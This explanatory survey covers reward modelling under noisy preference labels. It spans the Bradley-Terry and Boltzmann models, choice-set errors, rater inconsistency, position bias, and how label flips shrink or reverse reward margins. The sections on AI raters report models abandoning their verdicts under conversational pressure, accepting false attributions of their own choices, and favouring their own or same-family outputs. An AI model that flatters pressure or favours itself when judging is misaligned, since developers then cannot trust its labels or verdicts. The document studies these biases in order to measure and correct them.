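# How reliable reward models are when preference labels are noisy and raters have few options

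## How a reward is inferred from choices

A reward model is a learned function that scores the outputs of an AI system. Developers use one when they cannot write the goal as a formula. For example, most people can tell a good summary from a bad one, but nobody has a definition of a good summary that a computer could maximise. So developers ask a rater, who may be a person or another AI system, to choose between outputs, and they fit the reward model to those choices. Each recorded choice is a preference label. Developers then train another system, called the policy, to produce outputs that score well. The reward model is used in place of the rater during this training because the rater could not judge every output.

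Reward modeling depends on inferring what a rater values from what the rater picked. This inference requires an assumption about how raters choose, and most of the field takes that assumption from one small family of formulas.

### From preference labels to a policy

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) scaled the method up to deep neural networks. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips of simulated robots or Atari games and picked the better clip in each pair. One set of networks learned a reward from their choices while another network, the agent, learned to earn that reward. As training continued, the contractors compared clips of the agent's latest behaviour. They gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. Teaching a simulated robot to do a backflip took about an hour of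 human time.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual three-phase procedure for language models before proposing a shortcut. First, developers train the model to imitate good answers. Next, they sample two answers to each prompt, have a rater pick one, and fit a reward model to the picks. The reward model is often the same language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number as the score. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to train the policy to produce answers with high scores.

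Preference training is now one of several training stages, alongside instruction tuning and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks answers to, for example, mathematics problems (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Raters' labels matter most for tasks where no program can check the answer. The open Tülu 3 recipe used about a million preference pairs, and the final stage of DeepSeek R1's training combined verifiable rewards with preference-based reward models.

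The standard way to fit a reward model is the Bradley-Terry model, a rule from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. Write r(A) for the reward of output A. The probability that a rater prefers A to B is then

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big),$$

where σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The difference r(A) − r(B) is the margin of the pair. A margin of 0 gives a coin toss, a margin of 1 gives 73% and a margin of 3 gives 95%. Chess ratings work the same way, as Christiano and colleagues point out: the gap between two players' Elo scores predicts how often the stronger one wins.

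Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded labels as probable as possible. The loss for each label is −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), which shrinks as the chosen output's score rises relative to the rejected output's. If many raters judge the same pair and 75% prefer A, the average loss is lowest when A's score is about 1.1 higher than B's, because σ(1.1) ≈ 0.75. Disagreement between raters therefore leads to a small difference in scores, whether they disagreed because the outputs were nearly equal or because some raters were not paying attention.

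The formula uses only the difference between two answers' scores, so adding the same constant to the score of every answer to a prompt does not change the probabilities. A score of 4 on one prompt and 2 on another therefore does not show which answer is better. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes this point and adds that scores far from the labelled data are extrapolation. Sun and Shen (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue that a reward model need only put outputs in the right order. The right order is enough for picking the best of several finished answers, but not quite enough for reinforcement learning, where the size of the margins also matters.

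The reason lies in the training objective. If developers simply maximised the score, the policy would drift towards outputs unlike any that raters had judged, where the reward model is least trustworthy. They therefore subtract a penalty:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

Here x is the prompt, y the answer, π the policy and π_ref the starting model. The KL divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, and λ controls how strongly the objective penalizes that movement. (Rafailov and colleagues write this coefficient as beta, which has a different meaning below.) The best policy under this objective multiplies the starting probability of each answer by exp(r(x,y)/λ) and rescales the results so that they sum to one. Multiplying all the reward differences between answers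 by the same factor, greater than one, would therefore change the policy even though the order of the answers stayed the same.

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, starts from that solution and runs it backwards. If the best policy follows from the reward, then the reward follows from the best policy:

$$r(x,y) = \lambda \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \text{a term that depends only on } x.$$

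The last term is hard to compute, but it is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels because Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between the two answers' rewards. Developers can put the remaining expression into the Bradley-Terry loss and train the policy on the labels directly, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. In tests by Rafailov and colleagues on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as the three-phase procedure. But DPO makes the same assumption about raters, and a wrong label enters its loss just as it enters a reward model's loss.

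### More than two options

Bradley-Terry covers a choice between two outputs. Its general form covers a choice from any set C of options, which is the rater's choice set. A Boltzmann-rational rater picks option c with probability

$$P(c \mid r, C) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, r(c))}{\sum_{c' \in C} \exp(\beta\, r(c'))}.$$

With two options and beta equal to 1, this is the Bradley-Terry model again. Beta measures how reliably the rater picks the better option. At beta = 0 the choice is random, and as beta grows the rater gets closer to always choosing the best option.

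*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020), by Hong Jun Jeon, Smitha Milli and Anca Dragan, derives the Boltzmann formula in an appendix from Herbert Simon's idea that people settle for an option that is good enough. If all we know about how a rater chooses is that the rater falls short of the best available reward by a given amount on average, the distribution that adds no further information (the one with maximum entropy) is the Boltzmann formula, and each average shortfall corresponds to exactly one beta. This justifies the formula as a default when little is known about the rater. It gives no reason to expect that real raters err in this pattern, and what is known about them may well suggest a different one.

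A Boltzmann-rational rater errs mostly on close pairs and almost never when the margin is large. Christiano and colleagues doubted that their contractors behaved this way, since people sometimes press the wrong key or stop looking even when the answer is obvious. They therefore assumed that each answer had a 10% chance of being random. Under that assumption, no output has more than a 95% chance of being chosen, and no single label can shift the odds between two candidate rewards by more than a factor of 19.

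### From a choice to a belief

The Boltzmann formula runs from a reward to a choice. Reward inference needs the opposite direction, and Bayes' rule supplies it. The learner (the algorithm that infers the reward) begins with a prior probability P(r) for each candidate reward and updates it after seeing the rater choose c:

$$P(r \mid c) \;\propto\; \frac{\exp(\beta\, r(c))}{\sum_{c' \in C} \exp(\beta\, r(c'))} \, P(r).$$

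The numerator contains only the chosen option, while the denominator covers every option in C, including the ones the rater rejected, and differs for each candidate reward. A candidate gains probability when it scores the chosen option high relative to the alternatives. Giving the chosen option a high reward does not help a candidate that gives every alternative the same high reward.

What can be inferred from a choice depends on the alternatives. Jeon, Milli and Dragan's *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* illustrates this with a small grid world in which a robot has to reach a goal in a room with a rug. A rater compares two routes that both reach the goal, one across the rug and one around it, and picks the second. Reaching the goal adds the same amount g to the reward of each route, so exp(βg) appears in the numerator and in both terms of the denominator of the choice probability, and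 it cancels. The choice is therefore evidence about the rug but not about the goal. If the rater instead demonstrates the route around the rug, the path is the same, but the alternatives include every other path through the room. Many of those never reach the goal, so the demonstration is also evidence that the rater wants the goal reached.

So a choice has no fixed meaning until somebody says what else was on offer.

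### Explicit and implicit choice sets

Jeon, Milli and Dragan built a general framework on this observation. They treat almost any human behaviour towards a robot as an approximately rational choice. Applying the formula requires a choice set and a grounding function, which translates each option into robot behaviour. This translation is needed because the reward is defined over behaviour, not over sentences or button presses.

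| Feedback | Choice set | What an option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two outputs on the screen | The output itself |
| Demonstration | Every path the rater could have shown | The path itself |
| Off switch | Press it, or do nothing | The robot stays put for the rest of the episode, or carries on |
| Instruction in words | Every instruction the rater could have given | Any path that fits the words |
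| Hand-written reward | Every reward the designer might have written | The behaviour it produces in the training environment |

A robot can obey the instruction "Do not go into the water" perfectly by never moving. But a person who wanted the robot to stay still would have said so. When the choice set includes an instruction to stay still, the formula treats the person's decision not to give it as evidence that they wanted something else.

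The choice set is explicit in a comparison, because the learner knows which two outputs the rater saw, but implicit in a demonstration, because nobody lists the alternatives. A person who demonstrates a task searches a far larger range of options than anyone could display, and the learner benefits from that search. But Jeon and colleagues also point out that nobody observes an implicit set, so the learner must assume one, and if the assumption is wrong, the denominator is wrong. They warn elsewhere in the paper that a learner with a mistaken model of the person may end up with a worse reward than a designer could have written by hand.

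### What beta does, and the case for measuring it

With a single type of feedback, beta appears in the formula only multiplied by the reward. Doubling every reward and halving beta leaves the predicted choices unchanged, so developers who fit a language-model reward usually leave beta at 1. Beta matters more when a learner combines several types of feedback. Each type then has its own beta, and these values determine how much a clumsy demonstration counts relative to a careful comparison.

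Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2023), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, tested whether measuring beta for each type of feedback improves reward inference. In simulated grid worlds, they gave the rater a known reward, recorded the feedback, and chose the beta that made this feedback most probable. They then inferred an unknown reward, once with the fitted beta and once with the default of 1. They compared the results by regret, the true reward lost by acting on the inferred reward instead of the true one. When the simulated rater was very unreliable, the fitted beta gave much lower regret than the default, and nearly as low as the correct beta.

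Overestimating beta is riskier than underestimating it. Suppose a rater picks the worse of two outputs, and its true reward is 1 lower than the other's. Under the true reward, a learner that assumes beta = 1 calculates a 27% chance of that choice, compared with 0.7% if it assumes beta = 5. At the higher beta, one mistake nearly rules out the true reward. Ghosal and colleagues prove more generally that after a suboptimal choice, the likelihood of the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed beta rises. They advise choosing a lower beta when in doubt.

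The paper also claims that guessing a low beta does no harm with a perfect rater, because no reward then fits the choices better than the true one, whatever beta is assumed. But the proof omits the denominator of the choice probability. When it is included, a reward that exaggerates every margin fits a perfect rater's choices better than the true reward does, at any finite beta above zero. The advice to guess low may still be sound, but it is supported by the simulations and the danger of overconfidence, not by this proof.

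Beta also affects which feedback is worth asking for. Demonstrations carry the most information when the rater is highly reliable. When beta is low, comparisons carry more, because a noisy demonstrator can take many uninformative paths, while a well-chosen comparison leaves only two options.

Fitting beta, a single number, only partly corrects for systematic biases. When Ghosal and colleagues simulated biased raters, fitting beta helped with those who were short-sighted and those who attended only to the most intense moment of an experience, though a learner that knew the exact bias often did much better. It did not help with raters who overestimated the chance of good outcomes. A study with seven people gave similar results to the main simulations. Fitting helped with demonstrations, which the researchers had deliberately made difficult with a slippery control interface, but made little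 difference to comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The calibration also requires people to give feedback as if they held a reward assigned to them, which the researchers say is difficult in some settings.

### Three faults and a packet of peanuts

Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give an example of this inference going wrong. A shop stocks two packets of peanuts, an expensive one in flashy packaging and a cheap one in dull packaging with more peanuts inside. A shopper notices only the flashy packet and buys it. A robot watching her assumes that she saw both, and infers that she prefers flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

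Two changes to the shopper example illustrate the other faults that can spoil a reward model. In one, the shopper sees both packets and prefers the cheap one, but sometimes grabs the wrong one by accident. This is plain error, and its flip rate, epsilon, is the probability that a label is reversed. As long as these mistakes are random and rarer than correct choices, enough shopping trips will show which packet she prefers.

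She might instead see both packets but be unable to tell that the nuts in the flashy one are stale. She then chooses by what she can check. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the equivalent for text, in which a rater rewards a confident answer even when it is wrong. This error is systematic, meaning that it depends on the content of the outputs, and more trips only give a more precise estimate of how the packets look to her.

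In the original story, the shopper makes no mistake. She takes the best option in her real choice set, which contains only the flashy packet. Suppose the robot starts with two equally likely rewards. In one, she values the flashy packet at 1 and the dull one at 0, and in the other the values are reversed. If the robot assumes that she chose between both packets, with beta = 1, one purchase raises its belief that she prefers flashy packaging from 50% to 73%. The belief should stay at 50%, because with only one packet in her real choice set she would have bought it under either reward. If she makes the same purchase on ten trips, never noticing the dull packet, the robot's odds that she prefers flashy packaging reach about 22,000 to 1, even though it has no evidence for that preference.

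## How often human and AI preference labels are wrong

Preference data doesn't include correct answers, so researchers estimate the flip rate, epsilon, by comparing labels with other raters' labels, the same rater's later labels, or a model's predictions. Their estimates range from about 1% to 48%, and much of that variation comes from which comparison they use.

### Four things called noise

A slip is a choice the rater did not mean to make, such as pressing the wrong key. Disagreement is a difference between raters, who may each have reported their own preference correctly. A rater is inconsistent if they judge the same outputs differently on different occasions. A rater may also have had no preference until asked, and then formed one from whatever the wording or layout brought to mind. Psychologists call this a constructed preference.

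| Kind of noise | What reveals it | What more labels do |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | The rater's own corrected answer | Cancel it out, if slips are rarer than correct choices |
| Disagreement | Other raters' labels on the same pair | Show how opinion divides, without settling who is right |
| Inconsistency | The same rater's label on the same pair later | Average it out, if it has no direction |
| Constructed preference | The same question in other words or another order | Repeat the effect of the wording, unless the wording varies |

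A single agreement rate cannot separate these. Suppose every pair has a right answer and two raters each miss it, independently, with probability epsilon. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$P(\text{agree}) = (1-\varepsilon)^2 + \varepsilon^2.$$

HH-RLHF is a public dataset from Anthropic in which people chose the more helpful or less harmful of two chatbot answers. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) cites 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its raters, which gives a flip rate of just under 25% under the formula. Wu's own participants agreed with the recorded labels only 56.1% of the time, which gives about 33%. But the same agreement rates would arise if nobody had made a mistake and people wanted different things from a chatbot.

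### People who contradict themselves

Asking one person twice avoids this problem, because someone with a settled preference should answer consistently. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for such repeats in two public datasets. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, described in the previous section.) People scored chatbot answers in PRISM, and in PluriHarms they scored how harmful a prompt was, from 0 to 100. The researchers used a language model to find pairs of items with nearly the same meaning that one person had scored, and they called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, 19.9% of 683 pairs were inconsistent, compared with 35.7% of 673 in PluriHarms.

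For the median PRISM rater, 56.4% of pairs were inconsistent, compared with 19.9% of pairs overall. Both figures can be true only if the more consistent half of the raters supplied most of the pairs.

The PluriHarms rate is harder to interpret because it comes from only seven pairs of prompts, and the researchers judged that in four of these, one prompt deserved a higher harm score than the other. Some of the "inconsistent" scores are therefore correct. On the three pairs they considered equivalent, 29% of the ratings differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

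PRISM also contains 44 cases in which the same person gave identical answers scores at least 15 points apart. The average gap was 35 points. One person scored the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100. Judging by their own reading of the content, Ghafouri and colleagues classed 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, a term from survey research for answers from people who have no opinion to report. They classed another 14 as constructed preferences, four as signs of misreading and one as a real but unsettled view. They also report that every inconsistency over generic content was a non-attitude, but this is true by definition because they defined non-attitudes by content that gives no basis for a preference.

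Removing the most inconsistent raters from PluriHarms changed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. According to the abstract, filtering also moved average ratings by over 13 points. In the body of the paper, however, that figure is the gap between raters with below-median inconsistency and the rest, with the more consistent group giving harm scores 13.2 points higher. The correlation between a rater's inconsistency and their average harm score was −0.65.

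If inconsistent raters also tend to be lenient, collecting more labels will not average out their inconsistency. Some of the correlation may be an artefact of the scale, though, since a person who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to contradict herself. The 18.6% figure is not an error rate, because dropping raters at random from small groups would also change some majorities, and nobody knows which verdicts were right. The paper leaves open whether filtering improves a reward model.

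Carelessness probably doesn't explain all of the inconsistency, which persisted among raters who passed attention checks. Demographic and psychological traits predicted little of it. A flip rate in the Bradley-Terry sense cannot be calculated from these data, because a 15-point change in one answer's score doesn't necessarily reverse a choice between two answers.

### Raters who do not notice a swapped choice

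Wu tested how firmly people hold a preference they have just recorded. The design comes from a 2005 experiment in which people chose between two faces. Experimenters secretly switched the chosen face for the other, and most people failed to notice, a failure called choice blindness.

Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF. After four of the choices, they had to explain their preference on a page that presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. They objected to only 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 people objected to none. One participant had picked an answer that traced Lucifer's title "morning star" to the planet Venus. After the swap, the participant praised the other answer as "specific and accurate", although it called Lucifer a planet.

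The remaining 91% is not a flip rate either, because the swap came after the choice, whereas an ordinary labelling page records the choice at once. Participants also could not see the two answers side by side when they wrote their explanations, and only an explicit objection counted as noticing. Nine people who objected to none of the swaps at the time described them in a questionnaire afterwards. Still, the experiment suggests that many choices in this dataset reflect preferences so weak that people will argue for the opposite moments later. The participants' low agreement with the recorded labels is consistent with this.

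Wu also tried the swap on fifteen AI raters, with 200 pairs each. The AI rater chose an answer and gave reasons, and the next message calmly credited it with the opposite choice. Nine of the fifteen accepted the false attribution at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4% and 33%. An AI rater can reread its earlier message, so in another version Wu had it state only its choice. Four of the fifteen then accepted the false attribution significantly more often, while six still caught nearly every one. The abstract describes a surge from near zero to over 50%, but that is the result for one model, DeepSeek-R1.

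Open pressure swayed AI raters much more often than calmly misreporting their choice. When the message reported the choice correctly but insisted that the other answer was much better, the median AI rater gave way 91% of the time. This matters to developers who question an AI rater's verdicts in conversation, but it is weak evidence of how often labels are wrong in ordinary use, where the rater gives one verdict and receives no objection.

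### Letting a model decide which labels are wrong

Large datasets rarely contain repeat labels for the same comparison, so some researchers estimate noise by fitting a model and counting the labels that conflict with its predictions. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) did this for five public datasets, using a program called Cleanlab to flag the conflicting labels, to motivate SelectiveRM, its method of training on noisy labels.

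| Dataset | Who labelled it | Samples flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and AI | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | AI | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 39.0% |
| SHP | People | 47.8% |

The share of SHP labels flagged as wrong, nearly half, is not a reliable error rate, because nobody checked the flagged samples and the method seems badly suited to comparisons. HH-RLHF has 160,800 training pairs by Wu's count, and Pan and colleagues analyzed exactly twice as many samples, 321,600, so they apparently split each pair and treated one answer as good and the other as bad. When a rater picks the better of two good answers, splitting the pair marks a good answer as bad, and Cleanlab may flag it even though the rater made no mistake. The three datasets with low figures have scores for individual answers, which avoids this problem and may explain much of the gap.

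A low estimated error rate does not guarantee clean labels, because a model can flag only labels that depart from the patterns it has learned. Wu describes a scoring bug in UltraFeedback. Fixing it changed the preferred answer in nearly half of all examples. Somebody found the bug months after the dataset's release by inspecting the data by hand.

The reasoning is more plainly circular in *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025), which proposes combining AI labels with a small number of human corrections. Before testing this method, the researchers trained a reward model on all the human labels in HH-RLHF and in TL;DR, a dataset of summaries of Reddit posts. They reversed the human label wherever this model scored the rejected output higher, which changed 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% in TL;DR. They then used the resulting labels as the ground truth for every experiment.

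So the standard for judging the human labels was a model fitted to those same labels. Such a model learns what most of the labels have in common, so it counts an unusual label as wrong whether the rater slipped, held a minority view or noticed something the model cannot represent. It misses errors that most raters share, because it has learned those errors from the labels. The same circularity affects the paper's results. The 74.7% accuracy it reports for GPT-4o's labels on HH-RLHF is agreement with labels that a reward model had already edited.

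Xu and colleagues did run a check that avoids this circularity. They trained policies with DPO on the original and the reversed labels, then had Claude 3.5 Sonnet compare each policy's answers with those of the model before preference training. On HH-RLHF, the win rate was 51.0% with the original labels and 55.7% with the reversed ones. On TL;DR, it was 59.4% and 60.2%. This is some evidence that the reversals corrected more labels than they spoiled. But reversing a quarter of the labels could help even if only slightly more than half of the reversals were right, so the true error rate might be well below 25%.

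### Whether disagreement is error at all

Each of these estimates assumes that a pair of answers has one right label. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, argue that this is often false, and that picking a single winner discards answers that people had good reason to accept. For example, one person may say that Malaysia became independent in 1957, when Malaya did, and another may say 1963, when Malaya, Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore formed Malaysia. A rater who has to choose between these answers must reject one, even if she finds both acceptable.

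In one study, 20 Malaysian participants judged AI answers to 107 prompts on local and often value-laden topics. Three participants saw each prompt with three answers and could accept as many as they liked. For 85 of the prompts (79%), at least two answers were each accepted by two or more participants.

Chance would produce nearly the same figure. Participants accepted 65% of all the answers they saw. If each had accepted every answer at random with that probability, about 80% of the prompts would have had at least two majority-approved answers. The count is therefore not strong evidence that prompts have several valid answers, because it cannot distinguish coherent local viewpoints from random approval. Chua and colleagues have to rest their argument on the reasons participants wrote down, some of which do reflect practical or cultural considerations.

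If 60% of raters strongly prefer A and 40% strongly prefer B, the Bradley-Terry model fits a margin of about 0.4, a mild preference that no rater holds. Collecting more labels only makes the estimate of that margin more precise. Wu cites a 2025 paper by Zhang and colleagues, *Diverging Preferences*, which found that raters disagreed on over 30% of examples for systematic rather than random reasons.

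Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people differ, but warn against treating all disagreement as a difference in values. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Both may be consistent, and clearer instructions would help more than a separate reward model for each. Asking raters the same question more than once can at least separate random error from other causes of disagreement. If raters shared a view and differed only through random error, two of them would disagree about as often as one rater disagrees with herself. Disagreement beyond that level points to different values or different readings of the question.

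### AI raters against people and against right answers

AI raters do not get tired, and a developer can ask them the same question as often as necessary. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, ran 21 of them through three benchmarks in March and April 2026, collecting about 541,000 judgements. MT-Bench compares an AI rater's choices with those of human experts. JudgeBench has 350 harder items with labels for objective correctness. The results for seven of the raters show how much depends on the reference:

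| AI rater | Agreement with people (MT-Bench) | Accuracy (JudgeBench) | Position bias (MT-Bench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 96.4% | 0.038 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8% | 95.6% | 0.004 |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.6% | 81.2% | 0.083 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 84.5% | 79.1% | 0.094 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.5% | 80.4% | 0.125 |
| GPT-4o | 83.2% | 66.7% | 0.045 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 81.0% | 64.5% | 0.192 |

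GPT-4o, from 2024, got a third of the hard pairs wrong, while the best models of early 2026 got about 4% wrong. Agreement with people barely changed over the same period, and all 21 AI raters fall between 79% and 85%. Plausibly, the remaining 15% or so are mostly pairs on which people themselves disagree, so a better AI rater could not raise agreement much further.

JudgeBench uses only items with a demonstrably correct answer, but preference labels matter most where there is none, so we can't conclude that a strong AI rater has a flip rate of 4%. Rankings also changed a lot between benchmarks. For example, DeepSeek V3.2 came third on MT-Bench and thirteenth on JudgeBench.

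Norman and colleagues stress another reason for caution. Two raters who guess will sometimes agree, and Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement expected by chance. On MT-Bench, kappa came out 34 to 41 points below raw agreement for every AI rater. The paper attributes this to chance, but the arithmetic does not fit. If the labels divide evenly between "A", "B" and "tie", as the paper describes, chance agreement is about a third, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's 84.9% would give a kappa of about 0.77. The paper reports 0.51. The likeliest reason is that the raw agreement figure leaves out pairs that people called ties while kappa includes them. If so, much of the gap comes from how AI raters handle ties.

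### The order of the answers

Many AI raters favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. Norman and colleagues measure this position bias by showing every pair of answers in both orders and calculating how far the share of verdicts for the first answer is from 50%. Qwen 3 8B has a bias of 0.192, which means it picks the answer in one position 69% of the time.

A simple model connects position bias to the flip rate. Suppose a rater decides a fraction q of pairs by always picking the same position, and judges the rest correctly. The favoured position then wins 0.5 + q/2 of the verdicts, so the position bias is q/2. Half of the pairs decided by position are labelled wrongly, so the flip rate is also q/2. Under this model, Qwen 3 8B would decide 38% of pairs by position and get 19% of all labels wrong for that reason alone. The share of labels that position bias makes wrong could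 be higher, because a bias towards the first answer on some pairs and the second on others would cancel out in the measure.

Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash also gave almost perfectly repeatable verdicts, with a test-retest reliability above 0.95, so asking either of them the same question repeatedly in the same order would produce the same mistake each time. Putting the answers in random order makes the error independent of their content, so it averages out over many labels. Asking the rater in both orders also shows the developer which pairs are affected, because its verdicts on them conflict.

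A rater's bias also doesn't carry over reliably from one task to another. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that GPT-4o-mini favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. *BayesJudge* (2026) tested the same model on summaries and found that it favoured the second summary in 83% of the 329 pairs where its verdict depended on the order. Claude Haiku 4.5 had 908 such pairs in that test and favoured the second summary in 87% of them, yet its position bias on MT-Bench was small, at 0.041. Developers therefore have to measure the bias on the specific task they are using the rater for.

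The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that position bias is strongest when two answers are close in quality. In this respect AI raters resemble the Boltzmann-rational rater, which also makes more errors when answers are close in quality, but its errors do not depend on the order of the answers.

### Preference for their own answers

An AI rater may also favour text that it wrote itself. This is hard to establish, because a strong model's answers may simply be better. To control for this, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compares the rank that a model gives its own answer to a medical question with the rank that outside AI raters give the same answer. Every model tested ranked its own answer higher than the outside raters did, and gave a similar advantage to answers from its model family. Hiding the models' names made little difference;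 the effect was about 8% smaller when the raters could see which model had written each answer.

In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had AI raters score selections rather than generated text, which removed writing style as a clue to authorship. When authorship was hidden, the raters did not favour their own selections. They gave a selection a higher score when the researchers labelled it as the rater's own and a lower score when it was labelled as another's, regardless of who had made it.

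The two results may be compatible. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) cites earlier evidence that AI raters favour text with low perplexity, meaning text they can easily predict. A model can easily predict its own prose even without a name attached, but a bare selection contains no prose to predict. If this explains the results, hiding names protects against bias from the names but not against bias towards familiar text.

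A model that makes a mistake when solving a problem will probably repeat it when judging the solution, so it may choose its own wrong answer because of that mistake rather than a bias towards its own output. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore proposes measuring how often the rater chooses an equally wrong answer from a model of similar ability, and counting only the excess over this baseline as self-preference. The distinction helps explain the bias, but the label is wrong in both cases. Because the error is systematic, more labels from the same rater will not correct it.

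### Errors that AI raters share

Using several AI raters reduces label errors to the extent that the raters mislabel different pairs. Suppose three raters each get 20% of pairs wrong. If their errors are independent, a majority vote is wrong on 10.4% of pairs. If all three mislabel the same pairs, the vote is wrong on 20%, the same as a single rater.

The evidence on where real AI raters fall between these extremes is indirect. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* reports an advantage for family members, which suggests that models from one developer lean the same way. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) examines this family preference in panels where no AI rater scores its own output, and it cites earlier work in which AI raters favoured models that behave like them, even outside their own family. Such preferences would make raters' errors overlap, but measuring how much requires counting the pairs that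 two raters both get wrong. Two raters with 20% error rates would both be wrong on 4% of pairs if their errors were independent. The closer the real figure is to 20%, the less the second rater adds.

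## What wrong labels do to a reward model and the policy trained on it

Developers fit a reward model to every recorded label, including the wrong ones. A short calculation gives the effect of the wrong labels if raters make random errors at the same rate on every pair. The same calculation can give a much worse result if the error rate depends on the pair.

### Random flips shrink the margins

Suppose a rater prefers A to B with probability p, and each label flips with probability epsilon. A appears as the winner if the rater preferred A and the label stayed as it was, or if the rater preferred B and the label flipped. The recorded probability is therefore

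$$q = (1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p) = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\,p.$$

Subtracting one half from each side gives

$$q - \tfrac{1}{2} = (1-2\varepsilon)\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right).$$

When epsilon is below one half, p and q are on the same side of one half, so the output that raters prefer still wins most of its recorded comparisons. With enough labels on the pair, a reward model will put the two outputs in the right order. When epsilon is exactly one half, the labels carry no information.

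The size of the margin does not survive. The Bradley-Terry model turns a recorded probability q into a margin of log(q/(1 − q)), which random flips always reduce:

| True margin | Apparent margin, 10% flipped | 30% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.37 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 1.42 | 0.63 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 2.05 | 0.81 | 0.39 |
| Unlimited | 2.20 | 0.85 | 0.41 |

At a flip rate of 0.3, even an output that every rater prefers wins only 70% of its recorded comparisons, so no margin can look larger than 0.85. Large margins shrink most, so developers can't undo the effect by weakening the KL penalty in policy training, as they could if all margins shrank by the same factor. Suppose a mediocre answer is 2 below the best one and a dangerous answer is 4 below it. After 30% flips, they look 0.63 and 0.81 below it, so the gap between them falls from 2 to 0.18.

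The shrunken margins are also inconsistent with each other. The Bradley-Terry model gives each output a single score, so if A is 2 above B and B is 2 above C, A must be 4 above C. Flipping 30% of the labels shrinks each margin of 2 to 0.63, which would put A 1.26 above C, but it shrinks the margin from direct comparisons of A and C to 0.81. No set of three scores can match all three margins. If raters compare all three pairs equally often, the best fit puts A 0.97 above C. If they never compare A with C, it puts A 1.26 above C. The fitted reward therefore depends on which pairs the developers chose to show, and collecting more labels on the same pairs won't change that.

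This can reverse the order of two outputs that nobody compared directly. Suppose output A's true reward is 4 above that of a reference output, and raters compared the two directly, so A appears to be 0.81 above the reference. Output B is only 3 above the reference, but is linked to it by a chain of three comparisons, each with a true margin of 1. B then appears to be 3 × 0.37, or about 1.1, above the reference, and is ranked over A. A flip rate below one half therefore preserves the order within each labelled pair, but not always the order inferred from several pairs.

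### When the flips gather on some pairs

Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, use the same formula with a flip rate that varies from pair to pair. Suppose raters flip 5% of the labels on easy pairs and 60% of the labels on hard ones. For a hard pair in which A should win 60% of the time, the recorded probability is

$$q = 0.6 + (1 - 1.2) \times 0.6 = 0.48.$$

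B now wins most comparisons, and the apparent margin changes from 0.41 in A's favour to 0.08 in B's. More labels make the reward model more likely to learn the wrong order. If a fifth of all pairs are hard, the overall flip rate is only 16%, so a low average doesn't guarantee that the labels favour the better response in every pair.

Guessing alone cannot produce a flip rate above one half, so a higher rate means that something, such as a confident tone or greater length, systematically leads raters to prefer the worse output. The reward model scores all outputs with the same parameters, so how far this error spreads depends on what the hard pairs have in common with the easy ones. If the same feature determines the better output in both, the correct labels on easy pairs may outweigh the reversed labels on hard ones. But if the hard pairs depend on a different feature, such as whether a cited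 source exists, the easy pairs don't correct the error.

### Flipping labels on purpose

Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, flipped preference labels in four public datasets to test how much noise a reward model can tolerate. They used models of 350 million to 7 billion parameters and concluded that flips don't affect performance until they reach 30–40% of the labels.

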